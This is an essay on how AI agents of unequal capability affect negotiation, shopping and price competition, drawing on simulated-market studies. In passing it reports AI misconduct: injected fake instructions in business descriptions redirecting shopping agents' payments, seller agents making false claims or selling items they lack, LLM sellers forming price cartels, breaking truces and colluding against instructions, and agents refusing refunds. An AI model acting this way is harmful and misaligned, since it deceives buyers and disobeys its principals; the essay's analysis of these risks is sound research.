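A principal whose weaker agent gets a worse price still gains something from the deal, but an error by the agent can leave the principal worse off than having no deal. The principal's freedom to refuse doesn't protect it if the agent accepts on its behalf.

In the weakest tier of models that Liang and Xu tested, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract on which one side could expect to lose money. The rate was 0.6% in the middle tier and zero among the flagship models. Nearly all of these contracts came from two models that do not reason step by step before they answer. GPT-4o-mini had the higher rate of the two, at 36.2%.

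Yet in the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini went over its buyer's budget in only 0.36% of cases, the lowest rate of the nine models. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since comparing a price with a budget takes one step, whereas the retailer in the supply-chain game had to estimate revenue from uncertain demand. So an agent that reliably keeps to a spending limit may still be unable to tell whether a purchase is worth making.

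A strong opponent can also cause an agent to make mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues included negotiations in which no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3% of these negotiations on average, but in 11.5% when o3 was the buyer. When o3 faced itself, it never accepted a loss. In a deal like this, the seller loses more than the buyer gains, because the buyer values the item less than the seller does.

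Other mistakes stay within the principal's limits. Some weaker buyers in *The Automated but Risky Game* revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers also bargained less hard when they had larger budgets, and the average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest. A simple program can block any deal that breaks a stated limit, and Liang and Xu recommend such a check for weaker models. But the check won't stop an agent from overpaying within the limit, such as by paying 79 for something it could have bought for 50.

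### When skill makes the gain larger

If price is the only thing to settle, any gain for one side comes from the other. Many deals have several terms, though, and skilled bargainers can find combinations that suit both sides. For example, a candidate who cares mostly about salary can accept the employer's preferred start date in return for higher pay.

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises from a negotiation course for business students. In a job-offer exercise with several terms, pairs of students realised 87.4% of the possible surplus on average. Pairs of GPT-5 agents realised 96.0%, but pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents realised only 75.4%.

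In the supply-chain game, the order quantity affects the total surplus, as the start date does, regardless of how the two sides divide the payment. Too small an order leaves customers unserved, and too large an order leaves stock unsold. Flagship models realised 98.9% of the maximum surplus, and the weakest tier realised 91.0%.

Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side learns what it can from the other's offers and neither could do better by bargaining differently. Players who followed it would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98, and the flagships took longest. If each round shrinks the surplus as much as the experimenters told the agents it did, the flagships' advantage disappears, with 65.3% of the surplus remaining after the delay, compared with 65.4% for the weakest tier. The real loss from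 delay may be far smaller, since a round between AI agents takes seconds unless a person has to approve each offer.

The increase in surplus is probably too small to make up for a worse split. If a weak agent starts with half of a surplus of 91.0 and the surplus grows to 98.9, the agent comes out ahead only if its share falls by less than about 4 percentage points, to no lower than 46%. GPT-5-mini's share fell by about 7 points as a buyer and 10 as a seller when it faced GPT-5.2 instead of its equal. The surplus in those mixed pairs was also no larger than in pairs of identical models.

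*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful account of people who bargain for themselves while others use agents. In the experiment, 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player valued the colours differently. Everyone played three games in random order. In one, players could hand any turn to an AI delegate. In the other two, an AI could only recommend moves or comment on the player's own plans. With delegates available, groups realised 8.4 percentage points more of the possible surplus than all-human groups in an earlier study, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

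In the delegate games, people who never used the delegate to make an offer seemed to benefit too. Each got 21.8% of the group's possible surplus on average, compared with 20.1% for those who used the delegate and 17.9% for players in the all-human groups. A plausible reason is that the AI proposed larger trades than people usually do. The earlier study, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), observes that people seem to follow unwritten rules of fairness. Swapping one chip for one chip looks fair, but it can leave much of the possible gain unrealised.

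The evidence for this benefit is weak. The difference for people without a delegate was not significant after correction either, and the comparison group came from a separate study. People also chose whether to delegate, so those who declined may already have been better players. Games with an AI adviser had about as many accepted AI-made offers as the delegate games, and these offers created nearly as much surplus, yet people who ignored the adviser gained nothing. This suggests that the ability of those who declined to delegate explains at least part of the result in the delegate games. Players did not know when they were dealing with an AI, and might have been warier if they had.

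### A weak agent or none at all

An agent that makes no errors leaves its principal at least as well off as not trading, however small the principal's share of the gains. Whether the principal would have done better without an agent depends on how many deals they would have made on their own, and at what prices. *Project Deal* did not measure this, because none of its four markets had the employees trade for themselves. When Anthropic asked the employees whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes. Without even a weak agent, some of them would probably never have got round to selling their things.

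*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a review of negotiation research, describes a supply-chain experiment in which AI agents reached deals more often than people did. The review notes that this could increase both efficiency and inequality.

A weak agent can get its user a worse price than the user would get without an agent. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports a bargaining exercise in which the seller would accept as little as 225,000 dollars. Human pairs settled at 230,000, the middle of the possible range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini agents settled at about 225,000, the seller's minimum.

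But people who bargain for themselves can also lose to a strong agent. In a property exercise in *PieArena*, GPT-5 as the buyer got 60.3% of the surplus when bargaining against trained business students. The students always played the seller, so the role may explain part of the gap. In a hiring exercise with several terms to negotiate, the students and GPT-5 did about equally well.

A person's total gain depends on how many deals are made and how the surplus from each is split. In a hypothetical example, each opportunity to trade has a surplus of 60. A person on their own has time to pursue only some of the opportunities, while a weak agent pursues nearly all of them but bargains badly.

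| Situation | Worthwhile deals completed | Share of surplus | Average gain per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an agent | 40% | 50% | 12.0 |
| Only the other side has a strong agent | 40% | 40% | 9.6 |
| The other side has a strong agent, the person has a weak one | 90% | 20% | 10.8 |

Once the other side has a strong agent, the person does better with a weak agent than with none, because the additional deals outweigh the worse split. But they are still worse off than before anyone had agents. The strong agent reduced what they could get by bargaining for themselves, which makes it easier for a weak agent to be better than none. If the weak agent got 30% of the surplus instead of 20%, the additional deals would outweigh this loss too, and the person would gain 16.2 per opportunity, more than at the start.

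Errors can make using a weak agent worse than bargaining alone. Suppose the weak agent in the table also accepts a bad deal once in every 20 opportunities, at a loss of 50. Its average falls from 10.8 to 8.3, which is less than the person would get without it. The person may find this hard to discover, because a list of completed deals does not include the prices they would have got for themselves.

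## When the weaker side depends on what stronger agents tell it

Buyers often learn what a purchase is worth only later, if at all, so they rely on what a seller, a platform or an adviser tells them. The first welfare theorem assumes that buyers know the quality of what they buy. That assumption fails when the agents on one side can judge quality, or influence beliefs, much better than the agents on the other.

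### Hidden quality

In 1970 Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain how trade can collapse when buyers can't see quality. Suppose there are equal numbers of bad, middling and good cars. Their owners value them at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 euros, and buyers value each car at a quarter more. Every car is therefore worth trading, and selling one of each would create a surplus of 500 + 1,000 + 1,500 = 3,000 euros.

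Now suppose that only the owners know which cars are good. The cars are worth 5,000 to a buyer on average, so no buyer will pay more than that, and the owners of good cars keep them. The remaining cars are worth 3,750 on average, so the owners of middling cars withdraw too. Only the bad cars sell, and the surplus falls from 3,000 to 500. Owners of good cars can't prevent this by praising their cars, because owners of bad cars would praise theirs just as much.

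The harm in this example is the sales that never happen. The buyers know the averages, so nobody is fooled. A trusting buyer who pays 7,000 for a bad car that is worth only 2,500 to them suffers a different harm, a loss of 4,500. Distrustful buyers avoid that loss, but they also end up without the good cars.

A gap in capability between buyers can matter as well. Suppose buyers value cars at 60% more than the owners do. An average car is then worth 6,400 to a buyer, and all the cars can sell at 6,200 even though buyers can't judge quality. Then some buyers get agents that can recognise a good car from its photos and service records, and they buy all the good ones for 6,500. The remaining cars are worth 4,800 to a buyer on average. Buyers without such agents can no longer get a good car, and if they keep paying 6,200, they lose 1,400 on average. The total surplus is unchanged because every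 car still sells, but more of it goes to buyers who can judge quality.

### What people want and what their agents choose

A buyer's own agent can also make mistakes, since no instructions cover every situation. Hadfield and Koh say prices can still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

A calculation shows how much depends on independence. Suppose 10,000 agents are shopping for coffee machines, and each typically misjudges by 10 euros what its principal would be willing to pay. If the mistakes are independent and as often too high as too low, the typical error in the average is 10/√10,000, or 10 cents. Some people get the wrong machine, but manufacturers still get an accurate picture of demand. If the mistakes instead have a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average over n agents is

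σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where σ is the typical error of a single agent. With a correlation of only 0.25, the error in the average never falls below 5 euros, however many agents there are. Copies of one model share their training, so their mistakes may be far more closely correlated than that. If the model overrates a certain brand, almost all its users' agents overrate it, and the brand's price goes up although nobody likes it any better.

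Widespread use of one model also undermines the requirement that each buyer be too small to affect the price, because a developer can shift demand overnight by updating a model that millions of shoppers use. The difference from human shoppers is one of degree, since fashions and advertising already lead many people to make the same mistakes.

### Biases that platforms and sellers can exploit

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) gives another reason to worry about shared models. A sales trick that works on a widely used model works on everyone who shops with it, whereas people differ enough that a trick that works on one shopper often fails on the next. Sellers can find such tricks by trial and error without understanding why they work.

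*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that a product's position on the page strongly affected whether a shopping agent chose it. The size and direction of the effect varied between models, and upgrading a model could change its choices.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, while other agents answered for the businesses. They found a bias towards speed. When the researchers gave the customers' agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Going from 3 search results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

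One likely reason is that the agents seldom compared offers. Every model picked the first proposal it received between 60% and 100% of the time. A business with a fast agent could therefore win customers from one with better food or lower prices.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses lie in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, and others inserted text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected. GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. So a more capable agent can protect its principal from some kinds of deception. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may no longer accept the first offer.

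Affonso simulated a platform and its sellers both learning to exploit a shopping agent's biases. Six sellers of differing quality compete on the platform. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments, while the sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. Over 20,000 rounds, both shift towards whatever has earned them the most. The shopping agent is a fixed formula that favours products that are near the top of the list, have a badge or have embellished descriptions. Affonso set the strength of these biases to match measurements of real models.

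Consumers' gain is the quality of the product they get minus its price. When only the platform learned, this gain was 27.0% lower than in a fair market. When only the sellers learned, it was 9.6% higher, because the better sellers had higher margins and could afford more embellishment, so more embellishment indicated higher quality. Added together, these effects would be a 17.4% loss, but when both sides learned, consumers' gain fell by 37.1%. Once payment affects the ranking, a low-quality seller can buy a prominent place, where embellishment works best. The platform and the sellers never communicated, so a competition authority would find no agreement between them.

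The effect of sellers' learning on consumers depended heavily on the platform's ranking rule. With the rule held fixed, learning helped consumers when payment made up no more than two thirds of the ranking score, but hurt them badly when payment was the only factor.

These results assume that the shopping agent never improves and that its users never leave. A developer whose customers were losing a third of their gains would have a reason to fix the problem. Most of the harm came from the agent's bias towards products at the top of the list, and shuffling the list before the agent reads it would stop anyone from buying the favoured place. The danger is greater when the platform also supplies the shopping agent, because the platform then profits from leaving the bias alone.

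### Claims that buyers cannot check

Sellers' agents can make a market less informative even when nobody tells them to deceive. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toolflation*, using real software tools that retrieve data from Amazon and Instagram. For each site, they ran each of ten competing tools on 360 questions to find out which ones it could answer. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions, and four answered none. The researchers then gave each tool a seller agent, which could rewrite the tool's description after every round and was instructed only to get the tool selected more often. The buyers were the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and they chose tools using only descriptions of up to 300 characters.

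The researchers tested five models as sellers, and all five added more and more claims, including claims about data that the tool usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still chose well. The fifth was Gemini 3.8 Flash. By the end, its sellers' Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for any other model. These sellers also copied the wording of popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. The buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have achieved 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram.

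This resembles Akerlof's market with the price held fixed. The good tools stayed on the market but lost customers to useless ones. Neither buyer was a weak model, so greater intelligence helps a reader little when the text contains no information. The buyers resorted to choosing by a tool's position in the list, which suggests that newer models still have position bias, at least when they have nothing else to go on.

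Real buyers usually have more information than the buyers in this experiment, who could not try a tool first, see who had made it or remember that it had failed them before. Ratings and past dealings can reveal quality that a description conceals, as long as dishonest sellers remain tied to their records.

Agents mislead buyers more often when their principals tell them to act dishonestly. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents with ratings. After 30 simulated days, a new model took over 20 of the agents for a week. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these agents agreed to as sellers went through even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. Under instructions to exploit other traders, the figure was 33.4% on average and 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent,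 mostly from sales of items the sellers did not have. A week may be too short for bad ratings to drive such sellers out.

### One seller with many names

A seller with a ruined rating can start again under a new name, and AI makes it easy to run many names at once. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a simulated used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve apparent sellers. Across its experiments, a single deceiver controlled none, three, six or nine of those sellers. The deceiver sold only poor cars but advertised them as better ones, using a different writing style for each identity. When an identity's approval rating fell below 30%, the deceiver dropped it and opened a new one with a rating of 80%.

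The buyers' agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and they avoided most of the bad cars. The deceiver earned less than 5% of sellers' revenue with three false identities and 10% to 17% with nine. But bids per round fell from about ten to six as buyers turned down more offers. Some of that decline was unavoidable because only three honest sellers remained, but some may be the kind of loss Akerlof described, in which good sellers lose sales because buyers distrust bad ones.

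The deceiver's ratings fell well below those of honest sellers, but the buyers did not consistently use this difference. Karten and colleagues then prompted the buyers to compare each car's price, its description and the seller's rating. When the deceiver had six false identities, this reduced its share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even.

Training improved the buyer's defenses only slightly. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for spotting the deceiver and buying well. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, but it still bought from the deceiver 11% of the time. The gain looks more substantial because the number of false identities grew from three to about seven during training. However, the deceiver did not learn during training, and a real one would study what buyers had learned to look for.

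### Judging work after delivery

Some goods remain hard to judge even after the buyer has them. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) studied a market in which 25 agents hired one another for work such as data analysis and document editing. The agents ran on five models and had various specialist skills. Each contractor was guaranteed half the agreed price. The agent that hired it then examined the work and decided how much of the other half to pay.

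With trade, the surplus per completed task (the quality-adjusted value of the work minus the computing cost) was 1.58 times what the agents achieved when each did its own tasks. The quality of the work was also higher, and wealth was more evenly spread.

However, payment followed quality poorly. The agents could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but they could not tell apart the grades in between. For work that earned some credit but less than half marks, quality explained less than 3% of the variation in pay (a correlation of 0.16), so a contractor gains little by improving mediocre work. Even when the work was adequate, contractors received less than 95% of the agreed price 14% of the time.

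The underpayment probably came more from poor judgement than from bad faith, because telling the agents to be honest did not consistently reduce it. Repeated dealing seemed to help. Agents formed lasting trading relationships, and those that paid more generously tended to end up richer. When Liu and colleagues revealed which company's model each agent ran on, the agents traded mostly with others from the same model family, and quality did not improve.

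### The best case for competition

In these experiments, competition often rewarded whoever was fastest, most prominent or least scrupulous. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that it can also help users. In their model, a user consults several AI systems before making a choice. Although none of them shares the user's aims, the user can do nearly as well as with one that does.

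The main condition is that the user's aims lie within the mix of the advisers' aims. Write u for the user's utility from a choice in given circumstances, and U₁ to Uₖ for the utilities of the k advisers. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c

never differs from u by more than a small amount ε. The user does not need to know the weights. In an example from the paper, a doctor consults several medical AI systems. Each prefers better treatments but also favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every drug company sponsors one, the favouritism cancels out and the average of their aims matches the doctor's.

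Collina and colleagues show that, in any equilibrium, the user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide, minus 2ε. In an equilibrium, no adviser can do better by changing its own advice alone. Any adviser could switch to advising exactly as an aligned adviser would, and the user would then make the ideal choice. Since no adviser gains from switching, each one's utility under the ideal choice is no higher than its present utility. The same is true of the weighted average of their utilities, which is within ε of the user's own utility. The ideal choice can therefore be at most 2ε better for the user than the present outcome, because the error can enter once on each side of the comparison.

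For example, a shop sells dozens of washing machines that look alike to the user. Three are worth considering, and the rest score 1 out of 10 for both cheapness and durability. The user cares equally about the two qualities, but one adviser cares only about cheapness and the other only about durability.

| Machine | Cheapness | Durability | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain | 10 | 2 | 6 |
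| Sturdy | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Balanced | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the user had only one adviser, the price adviser would recommend the bargain machine and the durability adviser the sturdy one, so the user would get 6 either way. Suppose instead that the user tries both advisers and then follows the one whose advice works out better. If the user is about to buy the bargain machine, the durability adviser will get only 2, but it can get 8 by recommending the balanced machine. The price adviser has the same reason to switch when the user is about to buy the sturdy machine. As long as the user gets less than 8, at least one adviser gains by offering better advice, so competition ends with the balanced machine.

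For the weaker side to benefit from advisers with opposed aims, the advisers must also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor wants a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half the guilty ones, so a defendant the lawyer vouches for has a 50% chance of being innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit. The judge gets 5/3 on average, the same as from convicting everyone. When the two lawyers respond to each other, the judge learns the truth and gets 2.

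### When the advisers share a bias

Suppose there is also a fourth washing machine, which scores 5 for both cheapness and durability, and its maker pays each adviser a commission worth 6 points. Each adviser gets 11 when the user buys this machine and at most 10 from any other, so both recommend it and neither has a reason to change. The user gets 5, less than either adviser would have provided without the commission. The closest any mix of the two advisers' aims comes to the user's is ε = 3, so the theorem guarantees the user only 8 − 6 = 2.

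Adding an adviser who takes no commission and cares only about a low price would help the user, but adding more advisers who take the commission would not. The new adviser gets 5 from the sponsored machine and can win the user over with the bargain machine. This restarts the competition, and in the only possible equilibrium the user buys the balanced machine. So a single adviser can help by lacking a bias that the others share, even if its aims are otherwise far from the user's.

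Whether real advisers are varied enough is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues prove that if developers all try to match the user's values and their errors are independent, the average of enough systems comes close to those values. With ten options and ten possible circumstances, their formula requires 415 systems to bring the average within 0.1 of the user's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough if the average weights some systems more than others, but only a handful of companies build leading models, and those models' errors are hardly independent.

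The researchers also looked for suitable mixes among real models. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 differently worded prompts and had each version rate films. Measured against average human ratings, the best weighted mix had an error more than 70% smaller than that of the best single version. On ethical judgements the reduction was about 52%, though the standard there was another version of the same model. These are reductions in average error, whereas the theorem requires a limit on the error in every case, because a mix that is usually close could still be far off in the decision that matters most.

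Advisers who want only to make a sale fail the condition completely. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, each seller wanted buyers to choose its own tool whether or not the tool worked. Any weighted average of these aims gives each tool a fixed value regardless of the question, but a tool's value to the buyer depends on whether it can answer the question. If a tool can answer some questions but not others, the average must be wrong by at least half the scale for some question, so ε is at least 0.5 and the guarantee is empty. Adding more such sellers would not improve it. The doctor's advisers differ because each has some concern for the patient.

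### What the user must be able to do

The basic version of the theorem also assumes that the user knows how each adviser behaves, draws the right conclusions from what they all say, and acts on them. Another version requires less of the user, who works out which adviser would give the best results on average and consults only that one, as a company might after a trial period. But an adviser much more capable than the user might recognise the trial and advise well only while it lasts. The user would then choose an adviser based on misleading evidence, and a capability gap does the most harm in this situation.

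Collina and colleagues also consider a user who chooses better options more often but sometimes makes mistakes, and who honestly reports their opinion of every option after each round of conversation. The guarantee holds in principle, but the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds to limit the error in the user's estimates to 0.1 for ten options, with a 5% chance of failure. The formula covers the worst case, so ordinary conversations might need far fewer rounds, but it offers users no practical assurance.

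The advisers must meet demanding conditions too. They have to settle into an equilibrium, and *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cites earlier results showing that equilibria among several persuaders are hard to compute in general. They must also commit to a way of behaving before the user chooses, which fits a model with fixed weights better than an agent that remembers each user and adapts. Finally, they must not coordinate with each other, although rival sellers sometimes learn to coordinate on prices.

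In the small cases that Collina and colleagues could compute, with at most six advisers, users always did at least as well as the theorem predicts. Adding a second adviser usually improved their results markedly. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument from one user to many with different aims. A person can benefit from competing advisers without meeting every condition of the theorem, for example by asking a second adviser with different interests to criticise the first one's recommendation. The criticism is useful only if the person, or an agent they have good reason to trust, can tell which adviser is right.

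## Price competition between sellers with unequal agents

Prices are much easier to compare than advice. When several sellers offer the same good, even a simple shopping agent can find the lowest price, and sellers who expect this have to undercut one another. Buyers then benefit without needing to judge the sellers' agents. The size of the benefit depends on how much the sellers differ in capability and whether they keep undercutting one another.

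### The second-best seller sets the price

Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of a good and will pay up to 16 euros for it. Two sellers can each supply it at a cost of 10 euros per unit. If one charges 14 euros, the other can charge 13.99 and take every customer. They keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10 euros, below which they would lose money. This is the competitive price, and economists call the process Bertrand competition.

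Now one seller gets an AI agent that runs its purchasing and deliveries so well that its cost per unit falls from 10 euros to 4. It could still make a profit selling at 5 euros, but it can win all 100 customers by charging 9.99, which the other seller can't match. The better agent creates 600 euros of new surplus, and the customers get one euro of it in total.

| Leader's cost | Other seller's cost | Price | Gain per customer | Leader's profit per unit |
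|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | just under 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | just under 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

Buyers gain nothing when the leader's cost falls from 4 to 1, but they gain 4 euros each when the other seller's cost falls from 10 to 6. A third seller with a cost of 12 would make no difference. The runner-up also determines what buyers get if a better agent improves the product instead of cutting its cost, since the leader has to offer buyers only slightly more than the runner-up could. So if one agent becomes far better than all the others, buyers keep what they already had, but its owner gets nearly all of the added gains until a rival catches up.

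The leader may pass on a little more than this. If its costs are very low, it will go below 10 when the lower price brings in enough new customers to raise its profit. But the other seller now sells nothing and may close, which would let the leader charge 16. Reopening would hardly be worth the expense, because the leader can return to 9.99 the same day.

### How prices stay high without an agreement

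Sellers who face the same rival every week may stop undercutting each other. Suppose both now have a cost of 4. If they compete on price, it falls to 4 and neither makes a profit. If both charge 16 and share the customers, each earns 600 a week. Either could earn almost 1,200 in one week by charging 15.99, but if the other then cut its price to 4 for good, neither would make a profit after that.

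Write δ for the weight a seller gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price at 16 is worth

600 + 600δ + 600δ² + … = 600/(1 − δ),

which is at least 1,200 whenever δ is at least 1/2. Nobody has to propose or promise anything. Each seller only has to expect that the other will react to a cut. Economists call this tacit collusion. As Riemer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, it is largely legal, mainly because human managers were thought hardly able to keep it up without talking to each other. AI agents that watch prices constantly may find it easier. If the other seller reacts within a minute, a cheat gets a minute of extra profit instead of a week.

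The theory doesn't predict which price the sellers will reach. If each expects the other to undercut no matter what, charging 4 every week is just as stable as charging 16. Researchers therefore ran experiments to see which price sellers reach in practice.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program starts with no information and learns by trial and error how much each choice tends to earn. After long training against each other, their programs charged more than the competitive price, and when one cut its price, a temporary price war followed. Few firms would let a program that starts by guessing set their prices, but language models start with some knowledge of business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told sellers based on GPT-4 to maximise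 long-run profit and let them keep written notes. The sellers settled on high prices without being told to coordinate. Weaker models had difficulty doing the same.

### One model, very different prices

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where undercutting should be fiercest. In each period the sellers posted prices, and the one with the lowest price sold all 1,000 units. Sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales equally. On the scale shown to the language models, a unit cost 2 euros to supply and customers would pay up to 7.20. Most sellers chose from 21 evenly spaced prices in that range, so competition between two of them could stop anywhere from 2.00 to 2.52.

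The main experiments all used Google's Gemini 3 Flash but varied what information it received and how it set prices. A price-watching seller received the full record of up to 100 past periods, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every period. A summary seller received only a summary of how its own prices had performed. Every 25 or 50 periods, it set a probability for each price, and a program drew the actual prices from those probabilities.

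| Sellers | Runs | Average price paid (euros) | Buyers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summary sellers | 10 for each interval | 2.26 | 95% |
| A summary seller and a slower learning program | 10 for each of four programs | 2.84 to 3.46 | 72–84% |
| Two price-watching sellers | 5 | 6.44 | 15% |

The instructions do not explain the gap between 95% and 15%. The summary sellers that acted every 50 periods were told to put long-run profit first, just like the price-watching sellers, yet their prices fell as far as those of summary sellers with neutral instructions. All the prompts told the models to decide independently.

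What the model could see mattered much more. In a second market, where the two products were similar but not identical, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a digest, roughly halved the price increase. Having the model set probabilities instead of a single price left the increase as large as before. The models' notes fit this picture. Price-watching sellers usually wrote about the rival, for example about avoiding a price war, while summary sellers wrote mostly about which of their own prices had sold. (Such notes may not reveal what really drives a model's choices, as the researchers warn.)

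In the 72–84% cases, a summary seller faced an ordinary learning program, which tries many prices and slowly shifts towards the profitable ones. The language model took 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by charging less than its rival. The buyers' share in these cases is not directly comparable with the 91% they kept in most markets made up only of learning programs, because that figure comes from the end of ten million periods, and many of those programs were still experimenting after 2,000. The results therefore don't show whether buyers would have been better off without the language model.

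### The high price that a rival undercuts

Prices can also stay high while one seller regularly undercuts the other. In one run, a price-watching seller faced a seller that read a digest but could change its prices every period, and each could see what the other charged. After about 45 periods of low prices, both moved to the top of the range. During the last 100 periods, the price-watching seller always charged 7.20. Its rival matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less, which won it every customer in those periods. The rival earned 66% of the profit, and buyers kept 2% of the surplus.

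When the researchers hid the price-watching seller's prices from this rival, the two sellers' prices began to cycle. The price-watching seller kept its price near the top of the range, and the rival learned from its own sales that it could charge almost as much. The price-watching seller then undercut the rival for a while to win back customers before returning to its high price. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest". The average price was 5.20, and buyers kept 39% of the surplus.

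A seller can earn more than it would from real price competition by staying at 7.20, even if a rival takes most of the sales. In the first of these runs, the seller that held this anchor price earned about a third of the total surplus. When two summary sellers competed almost down to cost, each got 2.5%.

Adding sellers didn't reliably help buyers. Three markets that mixed price-watching sellers with digest readers left buyers 93 to 96% of the surplus, but a market of four price-watching sellers settled at a price of 7.20 and left buyers none. Each of these markets ran only once, so there is little evidence of how often either outcome would occur.

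The anchor can also fail against a rival that is far less capable in general but quick at pricing. Against a learning program that used each observed price to work out what every alternative would have earned, the price-watching language model got only 29% of the profit over 300 periods. The program kept its price one or two steps below the language model's. After about 200 periods the language model abandoned the anchor, and both prices fell to about 3.80.

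### Sellers that can talk to each other

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a vending machine business for a simulated year and negotiated with suppliers by email. In four games, the three models competed with machines at the same location. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol finished with $10,530 on average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930.

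None of the agents colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. This behaviour changed from one version to the next, so a result about one model may not hold for its successor.

The July 2026 test with the older models shows how little buyers may gain when a cartel breaks down. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, the sellers were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14, which is low enough to attract the rivals' customers but still 43% more than the sellers paid. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, and that it recognised price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust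 law, before moving towards similar schemes.

All three newer models earned less in competition than alone, by 12% for Opus 5.5, 25% for Grok 4.7 and 27% for GPT-6 Sol. Lower prices may explain part of the drop, but so may having to share customers. Competing on price also does not guarantee that sellers will treat customers well after a sale. Opus 5.5 refused customers refunds, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds.

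### From simulations to real markets

Critics of such experiments say that real markets have uncertain demand, differing costs, regulators and new competitors, any of which could push a high price down. Riemer and colleagues reply that real markets also have features that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons and the same few competitors year after year. They add that nobody can measure overcharging exactly in a real market, because nobody knows the true demand, so dismissing every simulation would leave regulators with very little evidence.

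The reply is only partly convincing. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, changing the format of the sales history was enough to move prices substantially. An effect that sensitive could easily disappear in a messier market, but it could also appear where nobody expects it. However, Riemer and colleagues found that agents running on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 colluded tacitly even when instructed not to.

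There is also evidence from real markets, though for older software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Stations did not announce adopting it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby but not at stations without any. This suggests the software weakened competition, since better demand prediction alone should have helped isolated stations too. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

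### Whether inequality between sellers helps buyers

German drivers were therefore better off when only one of two competing stations had the software. The example of the sellers with costs of 10 and 4 suggests one reason inequality might protect buyers. The seller with the lower cost already earns about 600 a week by charging just under 10. If both sellers charged 16 and split the customers equally, it would earn 12 on each of 50 customers, or 600, so it would gain nothing from the higher price.

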